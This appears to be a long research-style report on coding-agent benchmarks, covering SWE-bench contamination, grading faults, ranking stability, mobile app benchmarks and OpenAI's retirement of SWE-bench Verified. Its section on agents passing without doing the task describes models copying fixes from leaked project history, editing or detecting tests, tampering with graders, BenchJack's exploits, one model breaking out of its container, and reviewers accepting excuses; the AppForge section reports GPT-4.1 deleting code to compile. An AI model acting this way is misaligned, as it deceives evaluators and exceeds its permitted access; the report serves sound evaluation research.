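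Even recently created tasks can be older than the models tested on them. The SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard for February 2026 includes a version of GPT-5.4 dated 5 March 2026. The site marks such results as possibly contaminated because the model came out after the tasks were created. This rule is cautious, since training data usually ends some time before a model's release. But outsiders have to rely on the company for that cutoff date. Frequent renewal also keeps each set small, and the February set has 57 tasks.

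Another defence is to keep the tasks private so that they cannot end up in a public training collection. SWE-Bench Pro, for example, draws some of its tasks from companies' own code. But outsiders can't inspect private tests, and all three audits of SWE-bench's grading depended on access to its tests. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer still receives the instruction and whatever code the agent reads, and the benchmark's owner must trust the developer not to train on them.

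A benchmark's owner can also put a marker in every file, often called a canary string, which is a long random sequence of characters with a request that anyone collecting training data leave out documents containing it. Adding one takes almost no effort, and a model that can reproduce the string was almost certainly trained on files that contain it. But the marker works only if the people collecting the data look for it, and it is lost when someone copies a task without it. It is particularly weak for a benchmark like SWE-bench, because the issue, the fix and the tests also appear without the marker in the original project and its many copies.

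Rewording the tasks is another easy option. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested its effect on Verified. One language model rewrote each issue, another checked that nothing important was missing, and an engineer reviewed the result. Scores fell by 0 to 2 points across three models. Either the models had not relied on the original wording, or they still recognised the task.

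They then disguised the code as well. A program replaced the project's own names, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite` wherever the agent looked. They also changed the order of functions in the relevant files and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. They ran the tests on the reordered and rewritten code to confirm that the bug remained and everything else still worked. Renaming alone lowered the three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. With all the changes together, scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models, although the largest drop came from a model they tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

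Agents also spent much longer navigating the code. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same patch both times.

The disguise might also make a task harder for a model that has never seen it, because good names help anyone understand code. To check, Chen, Yang and colleagues applied the full disguise to 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which supports the view that the disguise mostly removes familiarity. But on Verified, the same model had solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. A similar drop here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could easily have hidden.

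### How far scores fall on new tasks

Every refreshed benchmark has reported much lower scores than SWE-bench. Aleithan and colleagues collected 548 newer issues from eleven of the twelve original projects. AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o solved 3.83% of them, compared with 18.83% on SWE-bench. However, the 3.83% excludes patches that passed the tests but were rejected by reviewers. Counting every patch that passed, as the SWE-bench score does, AutoCodeRover solved about 8% of the newer issues.

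*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which introduced SWE-bench-Live, reported a best score of 19.25% on its new tasks, against 43.20% on SWE-bench with the same settings. It also compared tasks from SWE-bench's twelve original projects with tasks from other projects, and presented the result as further evidence that agents had become too closely adapted to the original projects.

In the most recent comparison, GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on Verified and 17.27% on the 110 new tasks using the same harness, a difference of 29.5 points. Memory explains only part of this gap. Disguising the code on Verified lowered the model's score by 11.2 points, which leaves about 18 points unexplained. Some of that may be memory that the disguise did not remove, but much of it is probably due to harder or less carefully chosen tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o's score was half as high on the full SWE-bench as on Verified, even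 though the two were equally old.

Stronger models do far better on new tasks. On SWE-rebench's 57 tasks from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, and the top ten entries all scored at least 60%. The project's own team runs the tests and gives every model the same simple harness and prompts (*SWE-rebench*, 2025), although the leaderboard now also lists a few commercial agents for reference. SWE-rebench reports a standard error of 0.66 points for Opus 4.6, but this appears to cover only variation between repeated runs. If we treat the 57 tasks as a sample of all similar issues, the margin of error is about 12 points either way.

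SWE-rebench scores from different months are hard to compare. The model Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on the January tasks and 58.5% on the February ones, overtaking Kimi K2 Thinking, which rose from 43.8% to 57.4%. Between the two rounds, SWE-rebench had removed a limit of 80 steps, stopped giving models worked examples and, for some tasks, started telling them the names of functions that the tests call. The last change prevents false failures of the kind that affected SWE-bench. Because the tasks and the rules changed together, these figures don't show how much each contributed to the change in scores.

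### Whether the rankings hold

If a benchmark's faults raise all agents' scores about equally, it can overstate every agent's ability and still rank them correctly. In that case, someone who only wants to know which of two agents is better might ignore the audits.

*UTBoost* reports that correcting the grading changed 18 of the 44 ranks on Lite (41%) and 11 of the 45 on Verified (24%). Amazon's Q Developer Agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. The correction rejected seven of the Amazon agent's patches and three of devlo's, which left the two tied at 53.6%.

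But the changes were small. No agent moved more than three places on Lite or two on Verified. The agents that changed places had been at most four tasks apart (1.3 points on Lite, 0.8 on Verified), and several had been tied. On Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues measured a variation larger than 0.8 points between runs of the same agent, so the original order of these agents meant little. Wang and colleagues' corrections did not change the order of the three agents they studied. The order held even when they removed every patch that behaved differently from the reference solution, a far too strict standard, but LearnByInteract's lead over OpenHands shrank from 7.2 points to 2.2.

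Memory could distort rankings more than weak tests do, because models differ in how much they remember. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini led GPT-5.1 by 46.8% to 44.6% with the original code, but GPT-5.1 led by 36.2% to 35.6% with the disguised code. Both gaps are small enough to be chance. DeepSeek-v4-Flash led both models by more than 25 points with either version of the code. The evidence so far supports trusting only large gaps.

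Epoch AI rated the risk of contamination in Verified as high, but held that scores near the top would still be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. The disguise experiment fits this view, since DeepSeek-v4-Flash still solved 66.8% of the tasks without the familiar names. A near-perfect score is much less useful for choosing between models. Claude Opus 5 led Verified in September 2026 with 97.0%. With the same harness, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). First and third place were four tasks apart, the same margin that separated Amazon's agent from devlo before the corrected tests made them equal.

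## Agents that pass without doing the task, from 2025

A model taking HumanEval could only return text, but an agent can search a project's history, change the machine it works on and often reach the internet. It needs most of these abilities to fix a bug in a large codebase, but it can also use them to find someone else's fix or interfere with the grading.

An agent working on the expense form might find the maintainer's fix somewhere on the machine and copy it. The patch works, as it would if the agent remembered the fix from training, so better tests would not reveal the copying. The benchmark's builder can delete the copy from the machine but cannot delete a memory from the model. If the agent alters the test script instead, it can pass while the form still loses its text. An agent that attempts the fix honestly can also pass falsely, for example with a patch that fails in dark mode.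 A stricter test would catch that patch, but it would not catch an agent that controls the test script, because that agent can get past any test.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman count both copying and tampering as cheating, even if the agent broke no explicit rule. This makes sense for interpreting scores, though it is sensible for a programmer at work to check whether a newer version already fixes a bug.

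Training probably encourages agents to pass without doing the task. Developers train coding models on tasks much like those in SWE-bench and reward each pass, which reinforces whatever the model did to get it. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes one such training system, reports that models copied fixes from project history and code from leftover copies of the finished program, both in training and on SWE-bench Verified. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to do this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the persistence that helps a model with hard problems also gives it more opportunities for unwanted actions.

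### The fix in the project's history

When SWE-bench's builders restored a project's files to their state before a fix, Git kept the later versions of the code, which contained the maintainers' fix. In September 2025 Jacob Kahn reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents were finding these versions. One agent, working on the testing tool pytest, wrote that later releases had already fixed the bug and that it needed to apply the same fix.

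SWE-bench's maintainers had tried to remove the later history, but their code missed some of it. They said that only recent models had begun to look there, which would explain why nobody had noticed for almost two years. They also said that the leak affected a tiny fraction of runs and did not change the overall picture, but they based this on a quick preliminary search, and nobody had a way to check the old runs automatically. In its own tests, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, found that agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. Those agents looked up newer code on GitHub or installed a newer release of the project, so they did not need the leaked history.

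*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) reports that the maintainers issued new environments without the later history and did more cleaning in early 2026. These changes did not fix copies already downloaded, and Jain's company, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, was still using old ones. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports the same leak in Multi-SWE-bench, after others had found it in SWE-Bench Pro.

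Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4% on SWE-bench but copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the leaked history. Its corrected score was 76.2%, so the model could apparently solve most of the tasks whose answers it had copied.

### Tests that an honest agent must fail

An ordinary score does not show whether an agent solved a task or cheated. To detect cheating, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses a language model to alter existing tests so that they contradict the instructions. In the expense app, the instruction would still be to keep the text after rotation, but the altered test would require an empty form. An agent that follows the instruction must fail the test, so the ideal score is 0%.

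ImpossibleBench has two versions of each task. In the one-off version, a single expected value is wrong. In the conflicting version, the original check remains and a second check requires a different result from the same code. For SWE-bench, it excludes altered tests that either the reference solution or an empty patch could pass, which leaves 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It also includes 103 hard puzzles from LiveCodeBench. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. They were instructed not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one.

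GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as writing code that detects the test and returns the answer needed to pass.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions, using the conflicting versions:

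| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Puzzles | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
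| An option to stop and call for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and call for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero for the models tested, but agents then solved fewer of the ordinary, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still cheat in other ways.

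These rates show how often an agent cheats when it cannot succeed honestly and has access to the tests, as it usually does in a company's own repository. They do not show how inflated SWE-bench scores are, because SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent.

### Cheating in METR's evaluations

METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do on their own, had already seen similar behaviour in its own tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on OpenAI's o3, which METR found cheating in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems, o3 cheated in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times the HCAST rate. The 30% figure covers only o3 on RE-Bench, though Wang, Li and colleagues quote it as a general rate for both o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

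In one task, METR asked o3 for a faster version of a program. The model wrote one that fetched the answer the grader had already calculated and also interfered with the timing. METR suspects that agents cheated more on RE-Bench because they could read the entire scoring program, though the tasks may also have been harder and the harness was different.

The real rates of cheating may be higher. On RE-Bench, METR's staff investigated suspiciously high scores, and on HCAST they reviewed runs that a language model had flagged as suspicious. When they tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, each missed cheating that the other had found.

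Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real consequences. METR also asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the faster program followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the cheating there. Strict instructions did stop GPT-5 from cheating on the ImpossibleBench puzzles, so their effect seems to depend heavily on the model and the task. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a later METR test in which an Anthropic agent cheated even though the programmer had told it not to.

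### What an agent could get away with

Wang, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, investigated how high an agent could score by cheating alone. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that in April 2026 their program scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving a task. In a paper the following month, they tested ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, and achieved nearly perfect scores on nine.

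The program, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its weaknesses and build a working attack. The attack may use only information and actions available to an agent in an ordinary run. BenchJack found 219 flaws, which Wang, Li and colleagues sorted into eight classes. Some graders ran on the same machine as the agent, ran code the agent had supplied, or accepted results it could alter. Other benchmarks left answers within reach or gave the agent permissions it did not need. Some had gaps in their scoring rules, compared text too loosely, or used judging models that an answer could manipulate by including instructions to them. On SWE-bench Verified, adding a nine-line file to the patch got practically every task marked as solved.

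Repairs worked only where the basic design was sound. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original attacks, but BenchJack then found new ones. The share of tasks open to cheating fell by more than half in only four benchmarks, which did not include SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. With three rounds of repairs, that share fell below 10% in all four and to zero in two. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that a benchmark that does not properly separate the agent from the grader needs a new design.

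Agents cheat less often than the audit shows they could. On SWE-bench Verified, BenchJack could cheat on nearly every task, while NIST's lower bound for actual cheating was one run in a thousand. That bound is from 2025 models, though, and some newer models look for answers much more often.

### Rates for newer models

Jain ran several 2026 models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of issues from projects in various programming languages. In the first round, the agents had access to the project history and the internet. For the second, Cursor removed the history and blocked the internet except for downloads from approved software collections.

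| Model | Score with open access | Score with restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (highest effort) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (highest effort) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Cursor's own Composer 2.5 drops from second place to last among these five, so cheating can change rankings more than the weak tests in SWE-bench did. Part of each drop may have nothing to do with cheating, since an agent without internet access also cannot read documentation. Cursor has a private benchmark to promote, but the results make its own model look bad, so they are hard to dismiss as marketing. On SWE-Bench Pro, where Jain's team had a language model read the transcripts, 63% of Opus 4.8's successful runs had retrieved the fix.

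Removing the answers does not stop agents from looking for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, in an environment with no internet connection and no later project history. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, and at least one did so on every task except two. Those two were trivial, and one was to correct an email address in a copyright notice. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote that the setup looked like a benchmark and that the fix might still be on the machine. It searched the history, tried the internet and looked through the rest of the disk before planning its own fix.

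Gui blames training environments that leaked answers, which fits the *Maco-RL* account, but the experiment did not test how the models learned to cheat. The definition of cheating is also broad. It includes looking through software installed elsewhere on the machine, which can be ordinary research, as Gui accepts for one task about a faulty build. Gui did not test any GPT models.

Gui counted none of Opus 4.8's attempts as cheating, which is surprising given Jain's 63%. Among other differences in setup, Gui's agents could only read code and propose a plan, while Jain's had open internet access. Jain also notes that cheating increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. A cheating rate therefore depends on the setup as well as the model, as a benchmark score does.

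*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of SWE-Bench Pro, reports that the newer Claude Opus 5 looked for answers less often. With the internet available, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5.0%) and downloaded the task's own project in 25. It solved 99.4% of the tasks with those sites blocked, so finding answers there could have added little to its score. Such attempts can be serious even when they are rare, as in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its container and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for a cybersecurity benchmark's solutions (Willison, 2026).

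### Closing the routes

Benchmark operators now commonly remove later project history and cut off the internet during a run. Epoch AI does both for SWE-bench Verified. While Dan and colleagues were preparing their revision, a leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. These restrictions also make a benchmark less like ordinary work, where programmers look things up all the time. Jain suggests that operators first decide whether finding information is part of the skill they want to measure.

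Another precaution is to grade the patch on a machine the agent has never used. When agents in Dan and colleagues' tests could not download a library, they sometimes made a fake one outside the patch. Their solutions passed in the container where they had worked but failed in a clean one. The grader also restores the test files before running the hidden tests, which also helps agents that aren't cheating. With the old grader, 44 runs failed because the agent had edited a file that the hidden tests needed to replace.

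None of this catches a forgery in the patch, so someone still has to inspect the patches and the agent's steps. Reading every transcript takes too long, and NIST recommends using language models to help. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, Claude models reviewing transcripts caught 86–89% of the cheating on short puzzles but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one Django task, the agent's instructions were to stop using outdated setting names, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority. Opus 4.1 wrote code to satisfy the test and said this kept the program compatible with older code, and the reviewing model accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the explanation was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

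An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by doing less than it can without saying so. Evaluators have to read its steps to detect this, because a low score alone looks like inability.

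## The first benchmarks for app development, October 2025 to February 2026

An agent that does well on SWE-bench may still be poor at building apps. The typical SWE-bench fix changes about 15 lines of Python, while work on an app usually involves several kinds of file. To add a second screen to the expense app, for instance, a programmer might edit Kotlin code, the file that holds the button text, the app's settings file and the build script.

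MobileDev-Bench is a set of 407 issues from mobile apps. Their fixes change an average of 12.9 files and 334.6 lines, though a few very large fixes may account for much of that. Coordinated changes to several kinds of file are needed in 41% of the fixes. Leading models solved only 3% to 4% of the tasks when the relevant files had to be found automatically. They solved 12.7% to 15.5% of the tasks that needed changes to only one file, and none that needed changes to six or more.

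Apps are also harder to grade. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of AI systems that combine code and images, describes four mobile benchmarks that avoid this problem. They all grade something other than whether a real app works, such as how well a model reproduces a picture of a single screen.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers published three benchmarks with very different graders. AppForge runs complete apps on an emulator, AndroidBuildBench only checks that an app builds, and SWE-Bench Mobile searches the text of a patch without building anything.

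### AppForge: complete apps from a description

*AppForge* (Ran, Cao and colleagues, 2025) asks models to write 101 Android apps from scratch. The ideas for the apps came from F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps. Projects were considered only if they had at least 50 stars on GitHub, were written mainly in Java or Kotlin, and had been updated in 2022 or later. A language model rated these projects on qualities such as how quickly they could be built and tested, and the 200 rated highest became candidates.

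For each candidate, a language model summarised what the app does. A program then installed the app on an emulator and tried to use each function, for example by sending a message. At every step it recorded the elements on the screen, with their text and internal identifiers, and the tap, swipe or typing that came next. Another model turned each recording into a test, which repeats the actions and then checks that an element is, or is not, on the screen. The same model wrote the instructions from the tests. Five Android developers from the messaging app WeChat, with a combined 30 years of experience, reviewed every task in several rounds until they agreed.

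AppForge's instructions come from its tests, so they should mention everything the tests check. This avoids the mismatch between issues and tests found in SWE-bench.

The final version of *From Assistant to Independent Developer* (2026) gives a calculator as an example. The instructions list the buttons a user presses and specify that "48" should then appear in the element with the identifier `result`. The test presses those buttons and checks for "48" in `result`.

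The model receives an almost empty app and returns the files to add or change. The grader compiles them, installs the app on an emulator running Android 12 and runs the tests. An app succeeds if it builds and passes all the tests. The grader also runs a fuzzer, which sends random input to try to make the app crash, but these crashes do not change the success score.

### What the detailed instructions change

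Without the identifiers, a test that looks for `result` would reject a working calculator whose display had another name. But customers do not name an app's elements or list the taps they will use to judge it. AppForge's tasks already specify what the app should do and how each function should behave, and working that out is a large part of an independent developer's job. AppForge therefore measures how well a model can follow a detailed specification.

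Knowing the test cases also makes it easier for a model to pass without building a working app. For example, it could write a calculator that only recognises the listed button presses and shows the listed answers.

The tasks also seem to cover only a small part of each original app. The median F-Droid app in the set has 4,530 lines of code, while GPT-5's versions averaged about 355.

However, AppForge's main experiment is harder than ordinary programming in one respect, because the model has to write every file in a single response without ever building the app. Ran and colleagues therefore added a second round, in which models saw the compiler's error messages and could revise their code.

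### Apps that build but do not work

The table shows how many of the 101 apps built successfully and how many passed every test, before and after the models received the error messages.

| Model | Built, first round | Built, second round | Passed, first round | Passed, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 46 | 83 | 15 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 81 | 91 | 12 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 69 | 8 | 14 |
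| Qwen3-Coder | 28 | 86 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 75 | 1 | 1 |

GPT-5 achieved the paper's best result, with 19 successful apps (18.8%). It did much worse with less reasoning, and at the lowest setting only three of its apps passed in the first round. Claude Opus 4 produced 12 successful apps in the agent harness mini-SWE-agent, the same number as without it.

Many first-round failures had simple causes. About 73 of GPT-4.1's apps failed to build because they lacked one setting, `android:exported`, which Android has required since version 12. Compiler messages are enough to fix such mistakes, but they don't show whether the app does what the user wants. Even in the second round, fewer than a quarter of the GPT-5 apps that built passed their tests.

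GPT-4.1 often made its code compile by removing the part that caused the error. In a to-do app, a button was supposed to open a screen for creating a new list, but the model had not written that screen. When the app failed to compile, GPT-4.1 deleted the code that ran when a user pressed the button, so the app compiled but the button did nothing. Ran and colleagues count this kind of evasion in 91% of tasks for GPT-4.1 and 65% for Kimi K2, an open model. GPT-4.1's average app shrank from 367 lines to 58, and 66 of its apps did not start. AppForge's tests caught nearly all of these cases because they use the functions that the model had deleted.

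The evidence on crashes is less clear. Ran and colleagues write that over half of the apps that passed their tests crashed under the fuzzer, but the table they cite gives crash rates for all the apps that compiled. In the second round, 26 of GPT-5's 83 compiled apps crashed. A separate breakdown by crash type lists 25 GPT-5 apps, all of which failed to start. An app that does not start can hardly pass a test of what is on its screen, so few of GPT-5's 19 successful apps can have crashed. Most of Claude Opus 4's crashes happened after the app had started, so more of its 15 successful apps may have crashed.

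### Repairing broken builds

Getting an Android app to build is a real problem in itself. Son, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Android Build Repair*, cite an earlier study in which only 31.3% of 5,222 apps built without any changes. Their benchmark, AndroidBuildBench, contains 1,019 build failures from 43 open-source projects, which they collected in three ways:

- In 341 cases, a programmer's unfinished version did not build, but the final version of the same pull request did.
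- In 486 cases, they took a version that built and put back its older build files, so that the files no longer matched the code.
- In 192 cases, a language model tried to rewrite an existing change from its description, and the result did not build.

Each failure has a corresponding version that builds, so a repair is always possible. Son and colleagues tested agents on 184 of the failures, of which about 60% were errors in the app's code and a quarter were wrong settings. They withheld the project's history so that an agent could not simply undo the change that had broken the build.

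They mainly wanted to know which tools an agent needs. They started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google's Gemini CLI harness, which includes a shell, a tool that can run any command. They replaced the shell with three narrower tools for building the app, running any Gradle command, and switching Java versions. The agent could already do all of this through the shell.

With a limit of 30 calls to the model per task, the share of builds repaired rose from 54.3% to 74.0%, a gain of about 36 tasks. Without the limit, the new harness, GradleFixer, repaired 81.4%. Explaining the right commands to the agent that used the shell raised its score only to 58.9%. The new tools also raised GPT-5-mini's score from 41.5% to 59.6%.

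Son and colleagues think the narrow tools helped by keeping the agent focused and sparing it the details of each command. In one example, the agent with the shell found the fault, a value of the wrong type in a layout file. When its first fix did not work, it acted on a misleading warning about the Kotlin version, downgraded several components and caused new errors. GradleFixer fixed the same fault, then found and fixed a second one that the first had hidden. This example comes from tasks that only GradleFixer solved, so it illustrates the explanation but does not test it.

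A repair counts as successful if the app builds, and Son and colleagues describe no later test of whether it works. An agent could therefore pass by deleting the code that causes an error, as GPT-4.1 did in AppForge. The risk of a false pass is probably lower here than with a new app, because most of an existing app already works. False failures should be rare, since the grader accepts any repair that builds. The 81.4% measures how often the agent got an app to build, so the share of apps that still worked properly afterwards may be lower.

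### SWE-Bench Mobile: new features for an existing app

*SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can add features to a working app, a task that takes up much of programmers' time. It uses 50 features that engineers had built for the iPhone app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network with more than 300 million monthly users. For each task, the agent gets a requirements document of about 450 words and a codebase of around 500,000 lines in Swift and Objective-C, the two main languages for iPhone apps. For 35 of the tasks, it also gets a design of the screen. It submits a patch, as in SWE-bench. The code is private, so contamination is unlikely, but outsiders can't check the tests.

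Tian and colleagues tested 22 combinations of harness and model. Three tied for the best score of 12%, or 6 of the 50 tasks: the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.5, Cursor with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex harness with the open model GLM-4.6. Agents solved 18% of the tasks that required changing one or two files but only 2% of those that required changing seven or more.

The harness seemed to matter a great deal. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 12% in Cursor, 8% in Claude Code, 4% in Codex and 2% in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Tian and colleagues emphasise the sixfold gap between Cursor and OpenCode, but it could partly be chance, because the model completed only six tasks in Cursor and one in OpenCode. The share of individual tests it passed, 28.1% in Cursor and 12.0% in OpenCode, is better evidence of a difference.

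The paper also concludes that commercial harnesses consistently beat OpenCode, but in its own results GPT-5.1 solved three tasks in OpenCode, one in Cursor and none in Codex. The build-repair experiment is stronger evidence that the harness matters, because it changed little besides the tools and compared them on more tasks.

### Grading a patch by its text

Each test in SWE-Bench Mobile is a small program that searches the patch for signs of a required change, without compiling or running the app. A task has about nine tests on average. Tian and colleagues chose this method to avoid slow builds and flaky tests.

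One task is to raise the number of custom emoji a user can save from 300 to 999 and let the company change the limit later from its servers. Under the published criteria, the patch must remove the old limit or raise it to at least 450, set the new limit to 999, make the app get the limit from a server, change several files, and be nontrivial.

Cursor with Opus 4.5 passed four of the five tests. Its patch calls a function with an input named `defalut`, and Swift requires such names to match the function's definition exactly. Tian and colleagues assume the agent made a typing error. If so, the app would not compile, yet the patch passed the tests for the new limit and the server setting. The agent may instead have copied a misspelling from the company's own code, in which case the line is correct. Tests that only search the patch can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

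The method allows many other false passes. A patch could contain all the expected changes and still crash the app, place a label off the screen, never use the new code or break another feature. The criteria for one task require that existing functions are not damaged, but nobody can establish that from the text of a patch alone.

The tests may also reject correct solutions. In another task, a test required changes to at least five files and rejected a patch that changed four. If four were enough to build the feature, the agent failed for writing a more compact solution. Requirements like this may also explain part of the drop in scores on tasks with many files. Tian and colleagues tried to make the tests accept different names and file locations, and they confirmed that the engineers' own solutions passed. But that check does not show that the tests would accept other correct solutions or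 reject wrong ones.

They attribute 54% of failures to missing feature flags, which are switches that let a company turn on a new feature for a few users at a time. Some of these may be false failures as well, because an agent can fail for leaving out a flag that the requirements never mentioned. However, the company would expect a new engineer to learn from the existing code that new features need one.

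The grader also makes the results of a prompt experiment hard to interpret. Tian and colleagues gave Claude Code, running GLM-4.6, twelve prompts. One that asked for robust code and careful handling of unusual cases raised the share of individual tests passed from 19.3% to 26.7%, while the number of tasks solved stayed at five. The increase may reflect better code, but longer patches also give the grader's text search more to match. Without running the patches, we can't tell whether scores on this benchmark, including the best one, are too high or too low.

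### What each grader can detect

The three methods would treat the expense form differently. AppForge's grader would detect the lost text only if one of the recorded walks included rotating the phone, and the walks mostly follow the ordinary way of using a function. A grader like SWE-Bench Mobile's might search the patch for `rememberSaveable`. It would then reject a patch that fixed the bug with a ViewModel and accept one that used `rememberSaveable` for the wrong value. A build check would accept the original app with the bug still in it.

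| Fault | AppForge | AndroidBuildBench | SWE-Bench Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code does not compile | Detects it | Detects it | Misses it |
| A button does nothing | Detects it if a test uses the button | Misses it | Misses it if the expected code is in the patch |
| The app crashes on unusual input | May record it, but does not lower the success score | Misses it | Misses it |
| The screen looks wrong | Misses it unless an element is absent | Misses it | Mostly misses it |
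| An older feature stops working | Does not apply, because the app is new | Misses it unless the build fails | Misses it |

AppForge's method detects the most, but it depends on instructions that name the elements on the screen. Such instructions are harder to write for a feature in an existing app, because a good solution may reorganise those elements. Tian and colleagues plan to add simulator tests and Android tasks.

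None of the three graders properly judges how an app looks. *Looks Right, Works Right* (July 2026) introduced MobileForge, a benchmark that tries to do so. It uses 309 screens from 29 popular apps and checks that the model's version builds, that a user can move between its screens, and that it resembles the original. It does not require an exact copy, because a harmless difference of a few pixels would then count as a failure. Android Bench 2.0 also uses screenshots in its grading.

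### How old the scores are

All these scores come from models released in 2025. In May 2026, the *Analyze Results* page on AppForge Bench's website still listed only the paper's original figures. The newest models in the SWE-Bench Mobile paper are from the same generation as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and the build-repair experiments used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5-mini.

Models have improved a great deal since then. On Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench*, where agents build web apps from scratch, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 93.77% on 11 November 2026. Web apps are easier to run and test than Android apps, so this result can't replace a new AppForge score. But a current model would probably do far better on AppForge than GPT-5's 18.8%, particularly if it could build the app and test it before submitting it.

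## OpenAI stops reporting SWE-bench Verified, February 2026

While researchers were building the first app benchmarks, AI companies were still announcing new models with their SWE-bench Verified scores, but those scores had almost stopped rising. The best score went from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 0.1 points less than Opus 4.5. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI, which had created Verified in 2024, announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores and asked other companies to do the same. It said that many of the tasks models still failed had faulty tests, and that some of the answers had been in models' training data. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation five months later.

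### The audit

OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It picked out the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks, or 59.4%:

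| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are too strict and require a particular way of writing the code | 49 | 35.5% |
| The tests check features that the issue does not describe | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |

All 82 tasks had passed the 2024 screening, so the three developers who checked each one must all have missed the fault or thought it minor. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with two OpenAI researchers, Olivia Watkins said that faults are much easier to find when a reviewer can look at a capable agent's best attempt. Reviewers had far fewer good attempts to look at in 2024.

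### Two faulty tasks

The Python checking tool pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which mark the kind of value a variable holds in Python code. If the code declared `a` as text, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The maintainers' fix included a new helper function, `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name.

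The issue never mentions that name, so an agent might call its helper something else or not write one. Python then reports an import error before running any test in the file, and a patch that draws the right diagram fails. SWE-bench's filter for such tests missed this one.

The other example comes from SymPy. Its function `nthroot_mod` solves equations such as

$$x^5 \equiv a \pmod{17},$$

which means that x⁵ and a leave the same remainder when divided by 17. If a is a multiple of 17, such as 289, the remainder is 0 and x = 0 is a solution. A user reported that the function did not return it.

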